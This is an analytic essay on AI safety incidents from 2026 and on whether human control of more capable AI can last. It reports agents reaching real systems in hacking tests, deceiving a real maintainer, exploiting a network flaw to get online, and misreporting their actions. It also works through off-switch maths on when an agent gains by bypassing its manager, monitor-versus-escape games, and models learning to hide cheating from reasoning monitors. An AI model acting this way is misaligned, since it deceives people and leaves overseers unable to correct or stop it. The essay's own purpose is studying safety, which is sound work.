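A case involves a fault in the set-up if correct settings would have prevented the harm, and a fault in conduct if a better-behaved system would have avoided it under the same settings. Most of these cases involve both. The table includes the training run that led to OpenAI's September pause. In that run, a model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot.

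| Case | Fault in the set-up | Fault in conduct | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Internet open, prompt said it was closed | Continued after recognising a real company | Deviation |
| Claude Mythos 5, software package | Same | Explained away evidence that the internet was real | Deviation |
| Anthropic's internal model | Same | Broke in before establishing that the target was real, then stopped | Deviation |
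| AISI's Mythos 5 agent | No rule against involving outsiders, no live monitoring | Tried to deceive a real person | Deviation |
| OpenAI's September training run | Flaw in the network restrictions | Used the flaw to get online | Deviation |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None reported | Exceeded its task and misreported its actions | At most deviation, in tests |

Mint reports that in the September case an alert came after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run, compared with its target of half an hour for the most serious alerts.

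Anthropic considers its breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (a harness is the software and settings around a model). This is a reasonable account of how the breaches began, since the models were instructed to attack and, according to their prompt, nothing they could reach was real. It explains much less about Opus 4.7, which worked out that the prompt was wrong but continued. Anthropic itself says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing its package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

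Some of AISI's prompts also wrongly led the agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within the rules, which might explain their behaviour. But AISI found similar actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution. The other five models did nothing of the kind in 44 runs, which is some evidence that the settings alone didn't cause the behaviour. This doesn't prove that those models are better behaved, because a weaker model might behave just as badly if it knew how.

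Anthropic's newest model was the only one of its three to stop, but the company warns against concluding from three isolated cases that conduct improves as models advance. GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample, since it did worse than the older GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations.

### How far the incidents fill the gap

The review grades external validity partly on whether conditions are realistic, whether the sample of models is representative, and whether the models know they are in a test. The incidents were more realistic than the experiments because they involved real people and companies, but they do poorly on the other two criteria. Nearly all the actions at AISI came from one model, and the tasks were hacking exercises with the usual filters off. AISI also could not establish when its agent understood that it was acting on real people, or how far it thought the scenario was fictional.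 By the review's standard, the incidents would probably get "caution" for external validity, the same grade as most of the experiments.

The incidents add most to the evidence on strategic deception. The main objection to the experiments was that researchers had usually pushed the models towards deceiving someone. AISI's agent deceived the maintainer over a sustained period while pursuing an ordinary test objective, although nobody had told it to. The incidents also strengthen the evidence on agency, since the agents pursued long chains of steps against systems that nobody had prepared for them.

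The Anthropic and AISI cases add little evidence about other properties. No agent in them tried to copy itself elsewhere or prevent its operators from shutting it down, and the attempt at persuasion failed.

Situational awareness makes a model safer if its aims are acceptable and more dangerous if they are not, so a high score for awareness doesn't show which effect it will have. Researchers usually treat it as dangerous, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. In Anthropic's cases, however, the harm came partly from too little awareness, as all three models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise, at least for a while. The internal model stopped because it understood its situation.

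### Early warnings or ordinary security failures

The incidents can look like ordinary security lapses. People left connections open, assumed a contractor had closed them and did not read the logs. The Claude models got in through weak passwords and pages with no login. Willison (2026) writes that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies", which places responsibility on the institute rather than the agents. Ordinary precautions also worked, such as a maintainer reading the code before approving it and a registry scanning its packages. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked everything its models did, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. On this view, the remedy is tighter network controls, live monitoring and better instructions, which both organisations have promised.

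More worryingly, AISI itself concludes that it did not reassess the risk of giving agents open internet access in time. It had judged the risk acceptable for several generations of models, but the practice became dangerous when models grew capable enough to use that access against people. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls the conduct "genie behavior", which suggests fulfilling a request in a way the person never wanted. Scientific American reports that AISI had seen no clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

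The early-warning reading has better support, though the evidence is about how the systems behaved, not how much damage they did. An open connection explains how an agent reached a stranger, but not why it invented people to deceive him. GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour is even harder to blame on poor security, because nobody has reported a fault in its set-up and OpenAI had built it for customers. Configuration errors will also happen again. If a system is safe only when every setting is correct, people must never make a mistake to keep it under control, and a more capable agent will find more of their mistakes.

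Records of ordinary use, with the normal safeguards on, would be the best evidence of how common such conduct is. Most of what the public knows comes from tests, and from developers and institutes that chose to investigate and publish their findings. Anthropic and AISI both planned independent reviews by METR, which would at least let someone else check their accounts. Good test results may also become less informative, because a model that recognises an evaluation could stay within its limits there and exceed them with customers.

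## Can control hold when systems become more capable than their overseers?

A model can behave well for its evaluators and badly for its customers only if it can tell the two apart, and more capable models will probably get better at that. Several researchers argue that a large enough gap in ability must end human control, whatever safeguards people build. Their formal proofs rule out less than their papers' titles suggest, but their practical arguments, that overseers are slow and make mistakes, are harder to answer. The best reply is that people can limit what a system can do without limiting its intelligence, but this depends on barriers that the system cannot get around.

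### No checker can judge every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) that people could not reliably check a superintelligent AI before letting it act, even if they could state perfectly what counts as harm.

The proof builds on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no general method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Now suppose somebody had a checker that could determine whether any program would harm people. They could take an isolated program *T*, which can't harm anyone by itself, and write a new program with two steps:

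1. Run *T* on input *I*.
2. When *T* stops, harm people.

The new program does harm only if *T* stops, so the checker's answer would also reveal whether *T* stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the checker cannot exist. To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

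The proof has little to do with intelligence. By the same reasoning, no checker can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file, yet people use computers every day. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and that people are right not to worry. Their doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence is reasonable, but the proof doesn't support it.

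A checker could also refuse to approve anything it can't prove harmless. It would stop every harmful program, though it would also block some safe ones and so wouldn't meet the paper's definition of containment, which requires allowing every harmless action. Developers can also write programs that are easy to verify, as engineers have done for train scheduling, and a proof about arbitrary programs doesn't rule out verifying those.

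People can sometimes solve the cases they care about even when the general problem is unsolvable, as one of the paper's examples shows. It describes a theoretical machine with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 other machines of that size seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases.

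Alfonseca and colleagues reply that verification works only for very restricted programs, and that people want superintelligence for problems like epidemics and climate change, which don't fit such restrictions. This is a better argument than the proof, but it implies only that a system people can verify may be much less useful than one they can't.

### Perfect control and control that usually works

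Yampolskiy argues that no type of control can provide both safety and control with 100 percent certainty, which is a very high standard. To show this for explicit control, in which a machine follows orders literally, he imagines giving it the order "Disobey!" Obeying this order would itself be disobedience, so the machine fails to follow an order whatever it does.

This shows that no machine can follow every possible order. But the bicycle company doesn't lose control of its purchasing agent just because somebody can write an order that contradicts itself. The definition of control that Chin and colleagues use covers only goals that are plausibly attainable.

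Yampolskiy also argues that a superintelligent adviser would be useless if its values were the same as ours, and would take control from us if they were better. He overlooks advisers who share our values but know more. A patient and a doctor may both want the patient to recover, and the doctor is still useful because she knows which drug to prescribe.

He accepts that people could give up some capability in return for some control, and that such a system could be very beneficial and present only limited risk. He rejects this as a solution because he thinks there is no such thing as partial safety when human survival is at stake. For any single decision that is too strong, since a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is much better than a 10 percent chance. It is more convincing over a long period. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a formula for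 how long imperfect control would last. If control faces a test at regular intervals, and each test has a chance *p* of ending it permanently, the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half is:

half-life = interval × log(½) ÷ log(1 − *p*)

With one test a year, control has a half-life of about 69 years if the chance of failure is 1 percent per test, and about 693 years if it is 0.1 percent. Imperfect control could therefore last for generations, but to keep it indefinitely, people would have to keep making failures less likely or tests less frequent. If AI grows more capable and oversight doesn't improve, the chance of failure will probably rise instead.

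### An overseer fifty times slower

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that people could not keep meaningful control of a superintelligence built the way developers now build AI. He defines meaningful control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

Aguirre compares the overseer to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of her fast-growing company. A year at the company feels to her like a week. If she spends what feels like a day reading and answering a report, seven weeks have passed and her instructions are out of date. The real gap may be larger, since he has suggested elsewhere that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people.

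The slow executive can lose control even if her staff are loyal. If waiting for her would ruin the company, they have to decide most things without her, and she can approve only a summary simple enough for her to follow. This is why Aguirre thinks that even perfect alignment would leave human control impossible or meaningless. If the staff also have different goals from hers, they have weeks to prepare for each of her moves. Competition makes both problems worse, because a company that waits for its executive loses business to one that doesn't.

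The principle of requisite variety makes this argument more exact. It says that an overseer needs enough different responses to match what a system can do, and a faster and more capable system can do more things in more combinations than its overseer has responses for. Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He argues that people can't model a superintelligence, so they can't regulate one.

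The strength of this argument depends on what people want to control. Suppose the purchasing agent can go wrong in a thousand ways and its manager has only ten responses. She can't correct each fault individually, but if she only needs to prevent large losses, she can cut off the agent's access to the bank account, which works against all thousand. A fuse similarly protects a house from unforeseen electrical faults without any model of the appliances. Of Aguirre's five abilities, emergency shutdown has the best chance of surviving a large gap because it needs the fewest responses, far fewer than overriding individual decisions.

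A shutdown also has to come in time. Software can trigger it within milliseconds, so the overseer's own speed matters less, but somebody has to choose the trigger in advance. Ashby pointed out that a regulator that learns about disturbances only from the errors they cause can never be perfect, because perfect regulation would leave it no errors to learn from. A thermostat can work this way because a room can get slightly cold before the heating starts without serious harm. But a developer who learns of an escape only when a copy of the model appears on somebody else's server is too late to prevent it, so overseers need signs that appear before irreversible harm occurs.

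Aguirre accepts that formally verified systems, built with extreme care and made more capable in small steps, might in theory lead to a superintelligence that people control. He thinks developers would have to reverse their current priorities almost completely to achieve this, so his conclusion applies mainly to how they are developing AI now.

### When a system would accept being switched off

A shutdown works only if the system doesn't prevent it. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to stay on. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. Earlier work had tried to make a machine indifferent to its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead looked for conditions under which a robot would have an incentive to leave the switch alone.

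In their game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to sign a contract. It believes the contract has a 90 percent chance of being worth +10 to the company and a 10 percent chance of being worth −20.

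Sign at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

Switch itself off: 0

Propose it to a manager who is never wrong: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting is best for the agent because the manager would block the contract if it were bad. Her decision gives the agent information about what the company wants. If she pressed the switch at random, the agent would gain nothing by waiting.

Real managers make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the contract is good or bad, the value of waiting is:

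0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

This is more than 7 only when *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the manager is wrong a quarter of the time, the agent expects to serve the company better by bypassing her.

A more confident agent tolerates fewer mistakes from its manager. If it puts the chance of a good contract at 99 percent, signing without waiting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it will wait only for a manager who is wrong less than 2 percent of the time. Acting without waiting can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off.

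But the agent may be overconfident. Suppose the contract really has an even chance of being good. Signing it is then worth −5 on average, while waiting for a manager who errs 10 percent of the time is worth +3.5. The overconfident agent would still bypass her, even though the company needs her judgment in this case. Developers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the agent has more actions to choose from.

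The fixed error rate is a simplification, since people in the original game make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A manager who fits that pattern might wrongly block the good contract 12 percent of the time but allow the much worse one only 2 percent of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 7.9, so the agent would still defer to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, because the original assumptions about both are usually unrealistic.

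As an agent becomes more capable, it is likely to have better grounds for confidence in its plans, and its manager is likely to make more mistakes because she can't follow them. Both changes weaken the agent's reason to defer to her. The most important plans may also be the hardest to understand, so her mistakes may become more common as the stakes rise. Uncertainty about what people want is therefore a good reason for a system to defer to people of similar ability, but a weaker reason to defer to people far less able.

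The game also assumes that the robot wants what is best for the person. An agent that cares only about low prices has no reason to consider the manager's opinion of the contract. Even a well-meaning robot might disable its switch if it could learn what people want in some other way, because it could then gather that information first and decide for itself.

### Weaker models as guards

AI might help overseers make fewer mistakes. **Scalable oversight** is the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) found that people working with an unreliable chat assistant did substantially better than either the people or the assistant alone. The result is encouraging, but a hostile assistant would be harder to work with than an unreliable one.

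Engels and colleagues tested the hostile case. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent:

- **Mafia:** Five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate:** Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the guard judges who is right.
- **Backdoor Code:** A model hides a malicious function in a program, and the guard inspects the code.
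- **Wargames:** An AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides whether the AI got out.

They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The chance that a guard beats its opponent is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) ÷ 400))

Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the guard in general ability. Each model had a general rating, taken from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, and separate ratings for how well it played each role in each game. The researchers fitted lines to these ratings to make their estimates. In an ordinary contest, a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9 percent of the time.

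| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Helps both sides, but guards more |
| Debate | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) | Helps judges, hardly helps debaters |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Helps both sides, but attackers more |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Helps guards, hardly helps the escaping AI |

Against still stronger systems the estimates fall further, though debate levels off near 50 percent because a judge can always guess.

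These estimates already assume the best use of **nested oversight**, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which people then trust to supervise the next. Every step has to succeed, so extra steps can help or hurt. Suppose a task favours guards so much that a guard beats an equally capable opponent 99 percent of the time. Against a system 1,000 points stronger, a single guard would win only about 24 percent of the time. With five steps of 200 points, each guard would win about 97 percent of the time, and all five would succeed about 86 percent of the time. But if equally matched models each win half the time, one guard has a 0.3 percent chance against that system, and five steps reduce it to less than 0.1 percent. (Both calculations assume that greater ability helps the two sides equally.)

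The experiments are much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told the models to deceive, the hidden backdoors were often obvious to people, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. More capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but not at hiding them from the guard. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The exact percentages are therefore poor predictions, but the differences between the games suggest that people designing oversight should choose tasks that favour the guard and in which the guard gains most from being more capable.

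A guard that misses most forbidden actions can still be useful if the harm takes many steps. If it catches each action 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, and an attack needs 20 of them, the chance of catching at least one is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the attack needs only one action, the chance is only 10 percent.

### Having AI do the safety research

The most ambitious use of nested oversight is automated alignment research, in which AI does much of the work of making its successors safe. This could help with the slow-executive problem, because the research would speed up along with the systems it is meant to control.

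Developers' figures from 2026 show how much AI research their models do in general, but not whether the models are good at alignment research, which is harder to check than most engineering. Engineers can run a software patch against its tests, but nobody can fully test whether a training method will keep a much more capable successor honest until that successor exists. In the meantime, a deceptive model could write a very plausible paper arguing that the method works.

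A model could also mislead people unintentionally. For instance, METR's AI reviewers often adopted the point of view of the Hugging Face agents they were investigating. Such mistakes favour the system under investigation, and in automated alignment research they could carry over from one generation of models to the next.

Checking is easier when people can read why a model did something. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Anthropic and METR got much of what they learned about the incidents of 2026 from reading that reasoning. A monitor can recognise an admission of wrongdoing in a model's reasoning without being as capable as the model.

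Overseers may not always be able to read a stronger model's reasoning. In a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, a weaker model that read a stronger model's reasoning was good at detecting when the stronger one cheated on coding tasks. When the researchers trained the stronger model not to reveal its intention to cheat, it learned to hide that intention and went on cheating. Developers could also make reasoning unreadable without any deception by the model, for example by letting models reason in a compressed notation that is faster than plain English.

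The Hugging Face agents' cryptic messages are only indirect evidence that reasoning is becoming less readable, because the agents wrote them for each other and not as private reasoning. If reasoning does become unreadable, overseers will have to judge models by their actions alone, as the guards did in Engels and colleagues' games.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

Every method described so far requires overseers to keep up with the system in some way. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is the wrong goal. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a system's intelligence from its power to change its surroundings, and argues that people should concentrate on limiting its power. Many of the methods they recommend, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and giving each program only the access it needs, are already standard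 in other industries.

In November 2026, Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, turned a similar idea into a model. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, scores a system's intelligence (*I*), knowledge (*K*) and control (*C*) from 0 to 1. Control here means the actions that the system is able and permitted to take, not people's control over it. Its impact is:

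impact = *I* × *K* × *C* + *K* × *C* + *C*

A system can achieve things by making new discoveries, by following known procedures, or through access alone. A ruler of ordinary ability can cause enormous harm by controlling an army, while a genius who cannot act or communicate has almost no effect.

Suppose a system scores 0.9 for intelligence, 0.5 for knowledge and 0.2 for control. Its impact is 0.09 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.39. Halving its intelligence reduces this to 0.345, halving its knowledge to 0.295, and halving its control to 0.195.

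Control always comes out as the most important factor in Luuk's formula because he put it in every term. He describes the formula as a way to keep track of routes to impact, not as a measured law, so it can't be evidence that his priorities are right. It also treats the three scores as separate inputs, though a system might use its intelligence to gain access. If that raised its control score from 0.2 to 0.6, its impact would triple.

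Luuk lists what a fast catastrophe would require. A superintelligent system would have to exist, have the necessary knowledge or acquire it quickly, use that knowledge to gain control of something dangerous within days or weeks, and then misuse it. Preventing any one of these steps would prevent a fast catastrophe, though a slower or accidental one would still be possible.

He thinks the need for new knowledge is a strong barrier in the physical world. Archimedes was brilliant, but he could not have worked out relativity without measurements made two thousand years later. A superintelligent chemist would still have to make a drug and wait to see whether it harmed anyone.

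### What Luuk's simulation found

To estimate how much intelligence speeds up discovery, Luuk simulated an agent that searches for useful discoveries among many possible hypotheses, some of which it can test only after confirming others. At each step, the agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β*, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. Every test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. If a share *r* of the hypotheses is productive, a more intelligent agent finds the next productive one this many times faster:

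speedup = (*β*₁ + (1 − *β*₁) × *r*) ÷ (*β*₂ + (1 − *β*₂) × *r*)

Here *β*₁ is the more intelligent agent's value and *β*₂ is the other agent's. If *β*₁ is 0.9 and *β*₂ is 0.1, the speedup is about 6 when 5 percent of hypotheses are productive, and it approaches 9 as productive hypotheses become very rare.

Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each. A physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. In the scenarios with checkpoints, ten important tests need an authorisation that multiplies their time by 20 if they are digital and by 5 if they are physical. The times below are averages for finding everything the agent can discover.

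| Scenario | Ordinary agent (*β* = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (*β* = 0.9) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no added duds | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many duds | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little knowledge | 90 | 11 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with checkpoints | 146 | 52 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with checkpoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

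Luuk concludes that a large speedup doesn't have to mean rapid progress. In the physical scenario, the superintelligent agent is almost nine times as fast as the ordinary one but needs about 90 times as long as it does in the digital scenario. He also concludes that checkpoints slow superintelligent agents proportionally more than ordinary ones. In the digital scenario, checkpoints make the superintelligent agent take about five times as long and the ordinary agent 1.6 times as long.

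That is correct as a ratio, but the checkpoints add about 41 units of time for the superintelligent agent and 56 for the ordinary one. The superintelligent agent still finishes in about a third of the time. If defenders need a fixed number of days to respond, the added time matters more than the ratio.

The ceiling on the speedup also depends on how Luuk defined intelligence. If the weaker agent's *β* is 0.009 instead of 0.1, the ceiling is 100, and the simulated speedup in the digital scenario rises to about 55. Nobody knows where human researchers fall on this scale. The agent can't invent an experiment that tests many hypotheses at once, or build an instrument that makes later tests faster. Luuk acknowledges that the fixed testing time is his strongest assumption, and that better instruments could greatly shorten later tests.

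A more important assumption for the question of control is that an agent in the simulation can only wait at a checkpoint, and can't trick an official or break in. The results therefore show how much a secure checkpoint would delay a superintelligent system, but not whether the checkpoint would stay secure.

### What the recommendations would protect

Luuk's digital scenario is the exception to his own argument, because tests there are quick and the physical world doesn't slow anything down. He therefore recommends putting "physics in the loop". Before a system could reconfigure a power grid, two people might have to turn physical keys, each after confirming the request through a separate channel, so tricking one employee would not be enough. He also wants developers to keep models in an advisory role by default and keep critical knowledge out of their training data.

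These measures would have helped in most of the incidents of 2026, which involved systems with more access than their tasks required. They apply to systems at any level of capability, so they are worth having even if Luuk is wrong about superintelligence. But he concedes that companies have commercial reasons to give agents broad permissions and remove approvals that slow them down. Aguirre makes the same observation but, unlike Luuk, concludes that people will not maintain the controls they would need.

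Luuk's case against limiting intelligence is weaker. His own simulation shows that less intelligent agents make much slower progress in every scenario. He replies that if AI improves very quickly, nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge would also have time to work. That is a good argument against relying on an emergency intervention, but not against deciding in advance not to build a more capable system. Luuk adds that limiting intelligence would make systems less useful and that somebody else might build the stronger one, but limits on access also make systems less useful, and a competitor can ignore those too.

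### Whether intelligence can always gain power

Both sides agree that a system needs power to take control from people. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "power" to mean roughly anything, such as money or widely useful technology, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Luuk wants to keep that power away from AI, while Aguirre thinks a superintelligence would absorb it from its builders.

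Luuk says he would be wrong if every sufficiently complex system had a flaw that led to critical authority, and a superintelligence could always find it. Limits on access would then be futile, and alignment would be the only protection left. He doesn't think this follows from superintelligence alone. The system would also have to get the information and access needed to exploit the flaw, and act before defenders responded. How hard that is depends on how people have built each barrier.

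The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's agents escaped from confinement in security tests, but when AISI's agent tried to deceive a software maintainer, the maintainer refused its code. None of these systems was far more capable than the people and software it faced, so neither result settles whether control would hold if one were. People disagree about whether control can last because they make different assumptions about whether people can build, and are willing to keep, a barrier that holds however intelligent a system becomes.
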